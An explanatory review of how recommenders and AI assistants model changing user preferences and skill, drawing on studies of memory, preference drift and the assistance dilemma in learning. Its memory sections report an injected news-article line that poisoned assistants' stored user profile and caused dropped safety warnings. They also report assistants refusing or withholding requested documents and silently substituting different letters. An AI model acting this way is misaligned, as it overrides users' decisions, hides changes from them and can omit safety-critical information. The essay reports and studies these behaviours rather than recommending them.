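Here dev(t) measures how far day t is from the person's average rating date, and α is the person's own rate of drift. Accounting for drift cut the typical error of the largest version of the model from 0.8911 to 0.8799 stars. Accuracies on this dataset were very close together, so a gain of about a hundredth of a star was not trivial. The smallest version, with 10 numbers for each person and each film, was more accurate than a simple unchanging model with 200.

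Some of that gain came from changes other than people developing. Koren also tested a simpler model that predicts ratings only from how generously each person rates and how well liked each film is. Allowing for steady drift in a person's generosity lowered the error by 0.004 stars, and allowing for jumps on single days lowered it by a further 0.0126. Koren suggests that a jump may reflect a person's mood, or someone else in the household using the account. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by modelling change over time while learning very little about how people develop.

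Koren's test also doesn't measure the effect of missing data, because it scores predictions only for films that people went on to rate. Netflix's suggestions already drove about 60% of rentals, so its recommender had influenced which films people rated. The field has since moved to neural networks and models that predict a person's next choice from the order of earlier ones. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a simulation study based on Netflix data, estimates that going back to matrix factorization would lower engagement by 4%, and that random recommendations would lower it by 16%.

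The Python learner changes in one direction, which Koren's model doesn't assume. McAuley and Leskovec (2013) added this assumption in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*. They fitted five recommenders, one for each level of experience, to about 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. Each reviewer starts at some level and can stay there or move up, but never move down. The model infers from the ratings when each person moved up. Two people at the same level get similar predictions even if they wrote their reviews years apart.

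The model reduced the mean squared error on people's latest reviews by 14% on average compared with a standard recommender, and by 10% compared with the nearest alternative, in which the whole community changes together. The levels also look sensible. On RateBeer, reviewers at the lowest level rated almost all lagers higher than those at the top level did, while top-level reviewers rated almost all strong ales higher, with differences of up to half a star. A site using this model could detect that someone's tastes are changing as other people's have, and recommend what those people liked next before she has clicked on anything like it. Other people's data would partly make up for what is missing from hers.

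McAuley and Leskovec say that "expertise" is their interpretation of a hidden number. Nobody tested whether the experts could tell one beer from another. The experts gave the highest ratings to beers that the site already rated highly, so moving up a level may partly mean learning to like what the community admires. Similarly, a Python learner's liking for advanced lessons is weak evidence that she can write the code. The rule against moving down a level also excludes people who lose interest or change direction.

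### Whether deployed recommenders narrow people

The largest recent experiment is evidence against narrowing, at least for viewing as a whole. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day test on about 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test. The improvements raised viewing and moved it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain that a recommender falls back on hits when it has little data about other titles, and that better methods need less data to match a title to the right viewer.

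The experiment measured how viewing spreads across titles, not how widely each person watches. If a thousand people stop watching the same hit and each settles into a different niche, viewing as a whole becomes more varied, but each person's range may shrink. Both groups had personalized recommendations, so the experiment compared a newer recommender with a slightly older one.

Evidence on whether recommendations change people comes mostly from politics, and it conflicts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes. That is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but it cannot rule out a slow one. By contrast, PsyPost (2026) reports a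 seven-week experiment with 4,965 American users of X in which the algorithmic feed moved political opinions to the right. The researchers point out that earlier work had only switched the algorithm off for people who might have used it for years. Such a test would miss an effect that persists after the algorithm is turned off.

The X result is evidence that a feed can change people, not that it can keep them as they were. Political opinions are also a poor proxy for outgrown tastes, since someone can change her mind about a policy and still watch the same kind of video every evening.

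People's own choices also limit how much a recommender can influence them. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West describe a conflict between two kinds of study. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that people mostly reach such content by other routes, such as links from other websites. In the paper's simulation, the conflict disappears once users can reject what they don't like. The same may hold for the Python learner, who can scroll past the beginner lessons. But skipping them doesn't make an advanced lesson appear, so she would have to search for one.

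### When an agent does the choosing

When an AI agent chooses for a person, they can't even scroll past a recommendation. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (2026), Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School warned that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences". Her remark is based on *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), which consists of two studies.

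The first experiment used old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that the same person followed and asked which it would choose for that person, sometimes with a profile of the person and sometimes without. As a baseline, they picked one page of each pair at random. The model's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the random picks, by 0.31 standard deviations with a profile and 0.21 without one. But the profile made the choices differ more from person to person, because without one the model leaned more heavily towards popular pages.

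The second study compared people's own choices with those of AI agents, which is a better standard than random picks. 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, and the agents chose the same number for them. Agents with a profile drawn from the person's ChatGPT history matched people's own choices for range of topics, but their sets were 0.18 standard deviations less varied on a measure of how similar the items are to one another. Agents without a profile chose more varied sets than the people did, but the items they chose were far more popular.

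The evidence supports Matz's remark, though the narrowing was small in the more realistic study. The narrowing was larger when the agent picked items one at a time, and when it used the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item. The second condition is the closest to ordinary history-based personalization.

The second study also compared lists in random order with lists sorted by ChatGPT, with or without the participant's profile. The sorting made no significant difference to how varied participants' choices were. However, participants could reach all 150 items, unlike users of a home page that draws on thousands of videos. Neither study fed the agent's choices back into the profile, so both measured how narrow one round of choices was and could not show whether feedback would narrow choices over months.

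### Recommending for a goal

If clicks are a poor guide to where someone wants to go, a recommender could have a different goal. Knijnenburg, Sivakumar and Wilkinson argued in *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (2016) that recommenders should help people develop and understand their own tastes instead of just making choices for them. One of their ideas is to show people items that the system predicts they will dislike, or items it can't make a firm prediction about. On the Python learner's page, the system could explore openly by showing a short row of lessons marked as guesses, which she could ignore. The paper is a proposal and did not measure whether anyone gained a skill.

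Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues (2025), in *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System*, tried to measure learning in an app that teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. They broke that goal into smaller pieces of knowledge and skill, each linked to quizzes or exercises. In a two-week experiment, they randomly assigned 5,751 learners to one of three kinds of recommendation. One followed the preferences of learners with similar histories, one chose lessons by the outcomes they served, and one was a fixed sequence that the app's team had written for everybody.

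| Recommendation method | Sessions per learner | Click rate | Mastery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar learners' preferences | 6.16 | 0.303 | 0.390 |
| Lessons linked to outcomes | 5.02 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Fixed sequence | 5.63 | 0.303 | 0.464 |

The history-based method brought people back most often but had the lowest mastery score. The fixed sequence, which used no user model, had the highest. Click rates were almost identical, so a company that looked only at clicks would have had no reason to prefer any of the three methods. These results fit the worry that a record of what people liked is a poor guide to what they should learn next, but the study covered one app over two weeks, and Askarbekuly and colleagues did not establish that the differences were statistically significant.

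The mastery score is a learner's best result on any quiz or exercise linked to an outcome, or zero if she never tried one. A sequence that leads everyone through the quizzes in order will therefore score higher, even if its learners know no more than the others. Because the three groups took no common test at the end, the score, like the click estimates, partly depends on what the app showed each learner.

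## Assistants that remember who the user used to be

An assistant's memory of a user consists mainly of sentences, such as "new to Python, wants complete code," whereas a recommender's record consists mainly of clicks. A sentence can lead to more kinds of error than a click rate can. The assistant may fail to look it up, keep using it after it stops being true, apply it to situations the user never had in mind, or follow it when she has just asked for something else.

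### Writing, retrieving and applying a memory

An assistant with memory writes notes about past conversations, retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the model's input, as in Piskala's design. Some systems also merge the notes into a profile. *Leto* (2026), a design for agent memory, rewrites the profile between conversations. It combines related facts into one statement, leaves out preferences that newer ones have replaced, and loads the result before the user asks for anything.

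Writing a note to memory loses information that later steps can't restore. *HoMe* (2026) describes cases in which a system found the right note, but the note didn't record who had made the statement, when the topic first came up, or whether something newer had replaced it. The note that the Python learner "wants complete code" could be her own words, a suggestion from the assistant that she went along with, or a summary of what she requested that month.

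*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports how often three memory systems recorded an assistant's proposal as a general preference of the user. They did so in 75% of the memories they kept when the user had explicitly accepted the proposal, and in 35% when she had accepted it only implicitly. One system, LangMem, did so almost as often when the user had not taken up the proposal (77%) as when she had implicitly accepted it (79%).

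The system usually retrieves the few notes that most resemble the request, which it finds by matching words or comparing numerical representations of meaning. The model receives these notes only as text, so the weight they carry relative to the user's latest message depends on the model.

### Four different failures

| Failure | What it could look like for the Python learner |
|---|---|
| Not finding a fact | She mentioned a programming course in April, but the assistant doesn't look this up when she asks for help in June. |
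| Not seeing that a fact is outdated | The assistant has both the January note and the April remark, and still treats her as a beginner. |
| Applying a fact too widely | She wanted complete code for one urgent report, and the assistant now completes her practice exercises too. |
| Letting a fact override an instruction | She asks for a hint and gets a whole script, because whole scripts are what she usually wants. |

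These failures need different remedies. Better search helps when the assistant didn't find a fact, but it also makes an outdated or overly broad note more likely to reach the model.

Searching by resemblance can miss a relevant note that doesn't resemble the request. *Keep It InMind* gives the example of a nut allergy, which should change the answer to a request for macarons because they contain almond flour. The note about the allergy and the request have no words or obvious topic in common.

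Hints are harder for assistants to find than plain statements. *CUE-Mem* (2026) compares facts that users state outright with facts that they only hint at across many conversations. When systems had to recall a specific fact, they were 42.5 points less accurate on hints with one underlying model and 31.9 points less accurate with another. People who read the full histories did about equally well on both kinds (83.2 and 82.8), so the hints were clear enough. The systems also often used plain statements to answer questions that those statements didn't support. Users are more likely to hint at a growing skill than to announce it, so an assistant could miss their progress and keep relying on an old statement like "I'm new to Python."

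### How much preferences change around life events

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice that a preference is outdated. They first measured how often real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, each time rating 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food and competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. Participants also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again at the next survey.

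Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. The share would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

This is more direct evidence on changing tastes than the personality surveys offer, because the same people rated the same preferences before and after. But there is no comparison group for the 17.5%, made up of people to whom nothing happened, so some of the change may just be people answering the same question differently the second time. The participants were also unusual, in that almost all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

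### What HorizonBench tests

The test uses 360 simulated users, each with six months of generated conversations. A typical history is about 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), roughly as long as a 400-page book. Sometimes a life event changes several of the user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. The model must then choose which of five replies suits the user now. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

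In one example, a restaurant owner recovering from a breakup asks for more calm imagery and stories. After a fire at her restaurant and other events, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. When she asks for a "confidence jolt" before a radio debate, the right reply is a three-step plan. A reply based on her old preference would be a film-like scene of her walking to City Hall.

It isn't obvious that a fire would make someone prefer three-step plans, so Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer the new preferences from the events. For each of 60 questions, they showed three people the user's old preference and what the user had said about the event. The majority picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Most of the changes therefore do follow from the events, although these people had an easier task than the models because they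 knew which event to consider.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, with 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 points (25.1% against 27.9%), so most of the difficulty comes from something other than change.

When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly. This adds only about three outdated replies per hundred questions. The excess comes almost entirely from conversations generated by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for conversations from the other two language models used. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three sets of conversations.

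### How the filter affects the scores

To remove questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, Li and colleagues showed each candidate question to five models without the conversation history before testing, and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This left 4,245 of 45,006 candidates (9.4%). Five models guessing independently at random would all fail on about a third of the questions, so the right reply to many of the candidates must have been easy to guess.

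The filter also lowers the scores. In the remaining questions, a model that knows nothing about the user tends to rate the right reply below the others. A model that makes little use of the history will therefore do worse than chance, even when the preference never changed. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 12.5% overall. When Li and colleagues kept every question that at least three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points to 38.9%, while the gap between changed and unchanged preferences stayed about the same. The 52.8% is therefore a score on deliberately difficult questions and is weak evidence of how often an assistant would suit a real user.

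### One sentence that states the change

Li and colleagues also tested whether the difficulty lay in finding a fact or in recognizing that it was outdated. They took 200 questions and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and cut each history down to the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history (28.5% and 63.5%), so finding the right passages wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores to 49% and 69%.

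This is the best evidence in *HorizonBench* that models can have all the relevant facts and still fail to infer that the user has changed. But GPT-6 Astra missed half the questions even after the user had explicitly stated the change, so many of its errors must have another cause.

Memory tools didn't help. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for randomly drawn conversation turns, because an account of a fire, for example, doesn't resemble a request for a pep talk. Li and colleagues also had the two newer models write notes from the relevant conversations and told them to record any changed preference. The models scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered from those notes, worse than when they read the conversations themselves.

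### Why the old fact can win

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) also tested changes that users imply without stating. In one scenario, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and later asks for help planning the commute. Overall, the best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered suitably 55.2% of the time.

Whether an assistant catches an outdated fact depends heavily on how the user phrases the question. In the easier scenarios, where the old and new remarks concern the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of outdated facts when asked directly, but corrected the user only 30% of the time when the question assumed the old fact was still true. If the Python learner writes "do the script as usual", her request implies that the old note still applies.

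Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best existing memory system they tested. When a question presupposed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99% of those answers were still wrong. A prototype that decides which notes are outdated as soon as new information arrives raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model. However, it scored only 32% to 43% on ordinary requests that mentioned neither fact.

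Models can fail even when the user states every change. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B new values for the same item and asked for the latest. Of its 333 errors, 331 were earlier values of that item. In a related test with dialogues about preferences, they trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal activity. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, so the model had the information but selected the wrong version of it. Redirecting the model's attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors, at least when the question asked for that value directly.

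Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can hide this kind of error. On an existing test, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in multiple choice and free writing, but old preferences made up 29.4% of its mistakes in multiple choice and 82.1% in free writing. *HorizonBench* uses multiple choice, so it may understate how often assistants use an old preference when they write their own replies.

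*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between choosing and writing replies. After newer evidence had replaced a stored preference, eight models picked a suitable reply from four options 83.5% of the time (chance was 50%). When they wrote their own replies, only 47.9% were suitable, and 52% mainly acted on the stored preference.

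Dey and colleagues also had people compare kinds of reply. When a preference was settled, 90.4% of choices favoured a reply that simply acted on it. Once new evidence had replaced the preference, only 6.2% did. The rest were spread fairly evenly among changing course, checking with the user, hedging and asking for more information. People seem to have no one favourite way for an assistant to handle a change, but they clearly don't want it to carry on as before.

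### One remark applied to everything

A preference that is still current can do harm when an assistant applies it where the user never meant it to. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 everyday questions about topics such as health, money and safety. Each question came with stored facts that created a risk, and a list of critical points that a good answer would cover. Cahyono then added one line to the assistant's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", and counted how often an answer left out at least one critical point.

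| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

When the line was in memory, between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out a critical point gave no sign that anything was missing. The user would have no reason to connect the omission with something she said months earlier about a different subject.

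Most of the loss occurs because the answers are shorter. Across several kinds of stored cue, answers were 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical point, but only 3 percentage points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. A short answer can still be safe. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 23-word reply kept the warning about distance from the house.

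In another condition, the user did not state the preference but mentioned during an unrelated chat that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this as a general trait in 78% to 100% of cases. Later answers missed critical points somewhat more often, but the increase over the same chat without the remark was clear only for DeepSeek.

The largest effects came from an online news article in which Cahyono planted a line telling assistants that the user preferred very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time they summarized the article, and 93% of Gemini's later answers and 84% of DeepSeek's missed a critical point. Gemini's whole reply to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line and GPT-6 Luna rarely did, and their later answers didn't get worse.

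Cahyono tried two remedies on the hardest case, in which the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. Telling the model to keep critical information and admit any omissions led it to disclose most of them, but Gemini still missed a critical point in 58% of answers, down from 68%. Having the model list the essential points before it saw the user's profile worked better, lowering the rate to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek.

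These results show what the models leave out, but users may not end up missing the same things. When another model played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were worse in only one of the memory conditions, and only slightly. That model could fill gaps in the answers from its own knowledge, but a person who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning could not do the same. Language models also wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was Cahyono, who is not an expert in these fields.

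### When the record overrides the request

In the last of the four failures, the user states clearly what she wants, but the assistant follows its older understanding of her instead, without her permission. Yang (2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in" in *When History Overrides Intent*. A relational schema is the assistant's overall understanding of a user and of how it usually helps her. The term is narrower than lock-in in general because it covers only cases where the user has already changed direction and the assistant fails to follow.

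Yang contrasts this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users too readily. A sycophantic assistant gives too much weight to what the user says now, and a locked-in one to what she said before. The two need opposite corrections, so training an assistant to agree less readily might also make it less likely to adapt when users change their minds.

The first of Yang's three studies collected 118 public reports of assistants whose behaviour involved past interactions. In one, a user asked for one more image and called it the final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, described the requests as procrastination and refused. In another, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was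 delighted. Yang doesn't count this as lock-in, because the programmer had asked for the rule.

These reports show that people run into such behaviour, but not how often, because Yang searched for complaints of this kind and people post about what annoys or amuses them. Nobody could check the accounts against the original conversations.

The second study tested six models in a controlled setting. Over ten rounds, each model discussed with a simulated executive whether removing an employee called Alex had been right. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that went against the direction of the discussion. GPT-5.5 wrote the document in all 45 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same instructions with no prior conversation, they complied all 130 times, so the earlier discussion caused the noncompliance.

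Some of this resistance may not be a fault. In 38 of its 41 failures to deliver, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked the executive, who had given no reason for the reversal, to explain or reconsider. A human assistant might well ask the same thing before sending a letter that reinstates someone. Silent changes are harder to defend. Of the 197 documents the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and conciliatory wording. In a second scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this as stated. Another 36 announced a pause or delay, and the rest withheld the email.

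### The experiment with 360 people

Yang's third study examined how such responses affect people. The 360 participants imagined they had put $10,000 into a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. The lead investor then pulled out $6,000, and every participant chose to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. Yang randomly assigned each participant to receive one of six scripted responses.

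In one of the six conditions, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without mentioning the difference. Of the 60 people in this condition, 45 (75%) sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a cancellation and 8 sent nothing. When the assistant simply complied, 53 of 60 people sent the cancellation. Participants who got the wrong letter were no more likely than those who got the right one to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

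Many of the 45 may have been content with what they sent, since 34 of them said afterwards that they wanted a suspension and only 11 said they wanted to cancel. Even among people whose assistant had complied, 43.3% ended up preferring a suspension, compared with 70.0% of those who received the suspension letter. The 11 people who sent a letter that contradicted their stated wish are the clearest evidence of harm, but Yang measured their wishes only after they had sent it.

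In the three conditions where the assistant openly questioned the decision, between 47% and 60% of participants sent a letter, and every letter was a cancellation. The rate also fell, to 61%, when the assistant only asked permission to give an opinion. Part of this drop may have occurred because these participants had to repeat their request before they got a draft. An assistant that checks whether a user has really changed her mind may therefore stop some people from acting.

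The experiment shows that people often send a substituted letter, but it can't show how often a real model would write one, because no real model took part. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, which made a wrong letter harder to fix. In all of Yang's controlled tests, the history came from a single long conversation. The results haven't been tested on memories stored for months.

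### What users can see and change

A user who suspects that an assistant's information about her is outdated can inspect or switch off some of its memory. OpenAI's help page, reproduced in Chinese in Sina's *“引用已保存的记忆”如何工作?* (2026), describes two settings. One covers details the user asked ChatGPT to remember. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, so a remark about liking Thai food can influence a later answer about lunch.

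ChatGPT's newer memory system builds a profile that can include things the user never typed, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026). This makes the gaps in the summary that users see more of a problem. Google offers a comparable summary for Gemini, which users can read and change, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you*.

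Deleting a conversation doesn't immediately delete what the assistant learned from it, a point *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (Tech Times, 2026) makes about memories derived from old chats. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the memory summary can survive for another 30 days, according to OpenAI's help pages.

Such controls work well when a note is plainly wrong and easy to find. They help less when a note is true but the assistant applies it too widely, because the user would have to trace a missing warning back to a harmless-looking line about short answers. Telling the assistant outright about a change may work better than editing the record. If the Python learner writes in June that she now codes on her own and wants only hints, she supplies the kind of sentence that raised scores in *HorizonBench*, but she first has to realize that she needs to tell the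 assistant.

### Preferences, but not skill

None of these tests measures a change in skill. *HorizonBench* covers how users like an assistant to respond, and Guo and colleagues' dialogues include learning styles, but someone can switch from diagrams to reading without knowing any more. *Long-Horizon Memory Benchmark* follows simulated users for 15 months and divides their profiles into attributes, habits and preferences, with no separate category for skill. The broken leg in *STALE* changes what a user can do, but it is a sudden loss rather than a gradual gain.

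Cahyono came closer to testing how assistants respond to growing skill by adding a memory that the user worked in the relevant profession. The models' answers became no more complete, and GPT-6 Luna's missed critical points slightly more often. But the memory never changed, and the user was an expert from the start. A full test would need to follow a user who begins as a novice and later does better work without help, and check whether the assistant then helps less.

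Being a novice has no set end date, so learning also lacks the life events that *HorizonBench* uses to signal change. The Python learner could go from January to June without saying anything that implies she has improved, so an assistant that passed all these tests might still be writing her scripts for her.

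## The assistance dilemma: when help teaches and when it replaces learning

Even if the assistant had noticed by June that the Python learner could load, clean and plot a file on her own, it would still have to decide how much of the next script to write for her. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring programs, named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. It is hard because giving help and withholding it each have benefits and drawbacks. LearnLab, a research centre in Pittsburgh, lists them in its glossary entry *Assistance dilemma*.

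| | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving help | The student gets information she would not have worked out herself | She may engage less, or form no lasting memory |
| Withholding help | She has to produce the knowledge herself | She may flounder, get frustrated and waste time |

Educators have long argued over whether it is better to give students help or withhold it. Koedinger and Aleven expect neither to be better in general, because the best amount of help depends on the goal of the lesson and how much the student already knows relative to that goal.

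LearnLab's *Assistance* says that one way of teaching gives more help than another if students are more likely to perform well while using it. By this definition, the most help an assistant can give is a finished script that always runs. Help always improves students' performance while they have it, because that is how it is defined, but experiments are needed to find out how it affects their performance without it.

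The definition also covers things few people would call help. *Exploring the assistance dilemma* (2011) asks whether personalizing the setting of algebra problems counts as a form of assistance. If a football fan solves more equations when they are about football, the football setting is helping her. A tutor that always uses that setting collects no evidence of how she would do without it.

Much of the research uses Cognitive Tutors, programs that check each step of a student's solution and give hints on request. Students at Carnegie Mellon University saved time when a tutor for the programming language LISP pointed out each mistake immediately. They still had to correct each mistake and could learn from doing so, but they never saw what it would have caused later in the program. People who program alone need to recognize a bug from its consequences. If the Python learner's assistant repairs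 a wrong column name before she runs the script, she never sees the empty chart it would have produced.

### A formula for the right amount of help

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, try to turn the dilemma into a calculation. Their formula is:

L = [P × S_b + (1 − P) × F_b] / [P × S_c + (1 − P) × F_c]

P is the probability that the learner succeeds at a practice task. S_b and F_b are the benefits of success and failure, meaning how much she learns from each. S_c and F_c are their costs, for example in minutes. The top line is her expected learning from one task and the bottom line is the expected time she spends on it, so L is learning per minute. More help raises P, but it usually lowers S_b, because she learns less from a success that was mostly someone else's work.

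Suppose a Python exercise takes a learner 4 minutes if she succeeds and 10 if she fails. She learns 2 points from a failure, because she reads the solution afterwards. From a success she learns 10 points if she worked alone, 6 if she had a hint, and 2 if the assistant showed her the whole solution first. In January she solves 20% of exercises when working alone, so she learns an average of 3.6 points per exercise (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) in 8.8 minutes (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10), or 0.41 points a minute.

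| Help given | Success rate in January | Points per minute in January | Success rate in June | Points per minute in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.41 | 90% | 2.00 |
| A hint | 70% | 0.83 | 95% | 1.35 |
| The whole solution | 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |

Hints are best for the student in January and working alone is best in June, although only her success rates have changed. A tutor that waited until she rarely failed would keep giving hints for too long. If hints bring her success rate to 80%, working alone is better once she can solve 57% of the exercises unaided.

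The result depends almost entirely on S_b. If she learned 10 points from every success, however much help she had, giving her the whole solution would be the best choice in both months. Someone therefore has to measure how much less people learn when they succeed with help, which requires testing them later, without help, after each level of help. The points in my table could be badly wrong for a real learner.

 

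Pavlik and Koedinger report a working model for one kind of help, the gap between practice sessions. A short gap makes the answer easier to remember, so it counts as help under LearnLab's definition. A longer gap makes failure more likely but each success more valuable, so the best gap lies somewhere in between. They also describe progress on how to balance study with testing and examples with problems. But drilling facts is much simpler than writing a script, and they still call the assistance dilemma one of the fundamental unsolved problems in the science of learning.

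### Why help can stop working

The switch from hints to working alone resembles an experimental finding called expertise reversal, in which guidance that helps beginners can stop helping people who know more, or even hold them back. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains this with cognitive load theory. Working memory can handle only a few new pieces of information at once, but people get around this limit by storing organized knowledge in long-term memory. A beginner has to work out each of the five lines that load and tidy a file, while someone who has written them many times can treat them as one step.

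A beginner has no stored knowledge to guide her, so she has to search by trial and error, which can use up the mental capacity she needs for learning. An explanation of what to do frees that capacity. Once she knows the material, the same explanation is redundant, but she still has to read it and match it to her own understanding, which takes up capacity she could have used to learn something new.

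*Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction* (Kalyuga et al., 2000) tested this on trade apprentices. In the first experiment, inexperienced apprentices studied a diagram with written text, spoken text, both, or neither. Spoken text worked better than written text. It also beat the diagram alone, by 1.18 standard deviations according to Kalyuga's later review. After the apprentices had further training, the researchers compared the spoken-text and diagram-only groups again. This time the diagram alone worked better, by 0.62 standard deviations.

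This is strong evidence against a fixed profile of a learner, because the apprentices themselves had changed. A program that recorded "learns best from narrated diagrams" at the start would have been right at first but would later have held them back. The apprentices also changed quickly. Kalyuga and colleagues chose narrow tasks so that people could improve noticeably within several weeks, whereas average personality traits barely change in a year.

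Most other studies compare people who know more about a subject with others who know less. In one that Kalyuga reviews, fifth-grade pupils understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above difficult words, while university students did better with a glossary at the end. The definitions slowed down readers who didn't need them. *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment* (Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar reversal among 185 engineering students who saw a worked example either before or after trying a problem.

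Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarizes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little learned more with a lot of support than with a little, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students who knew more learned less, by 0.428. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. On average, withholding support from beginners reduced their learning about as much as giving a lot of it to more knowledgeable students reduced theirs, so removing help too soon is also a risk.

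Not every study finds a reversal. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of teaching material. They found that worked examples took the least time and mental effort, and saw no sign that the best material depended on prior knowledge. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes conflicting results, including a study in which worked examples in mathematical argumentation were particularly effective for students who already knew more. Some kinds of help may also do little for complete beginners. *Learning From Multiple Representations* points out that highlighting the important words in a text doesn't help readers who don't know what the words mean, so people with a middling level of knowledge may gain the most.

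Whether help is useful depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the learner's knowledge. Kalyuga describes a chemistry simulation in which pictures, such as a burner for temperature, helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more when the simulation involved two quantities at a time. With three quantities, the pictures helped both groups. Kalyuga therefore uses "expert" for someone fluent at a particular kind of task, so that even a preschool child can be an expert at paper folding. A single entry for "Python level" would be too coarse to describe the learner, who by June is an expert at loading a file but a beginner at almost everything else.

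A second explanation for the reversal is motivation. Learning & the Brain reports that support can make a beginner feel more competent but leave someone more experienced feeling less independent. If the problem is the effort of reading redundant explanations, it may be enough to fold them away so that people can ignore them, but that may not work if people mind being treated as beginners.

### Learning styles as a profile that never changes

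The theory of learning styles divides people into visual, auditory and kinaesthetic learners, who supposedly learn best by seeing, hearing and doing, and recommends teaching each group in its own style. If the theory were right, personalization would be much easier, because a tutoring program could ask about a person's style once and use the answer for years.

Some people prefer diagrams, but that doesn't show they learn more from them. To test the theory of learning styles properly, researchers would sort people by style, randomly assign them to a visual or an auditory lesson, and give everyone the same exam. The theory predicts that visual learners will do better after the visual lesson and auditory learners after the auditory one. If both groups do better after the visual lesson, it makes sense to give that lesson to everyone.

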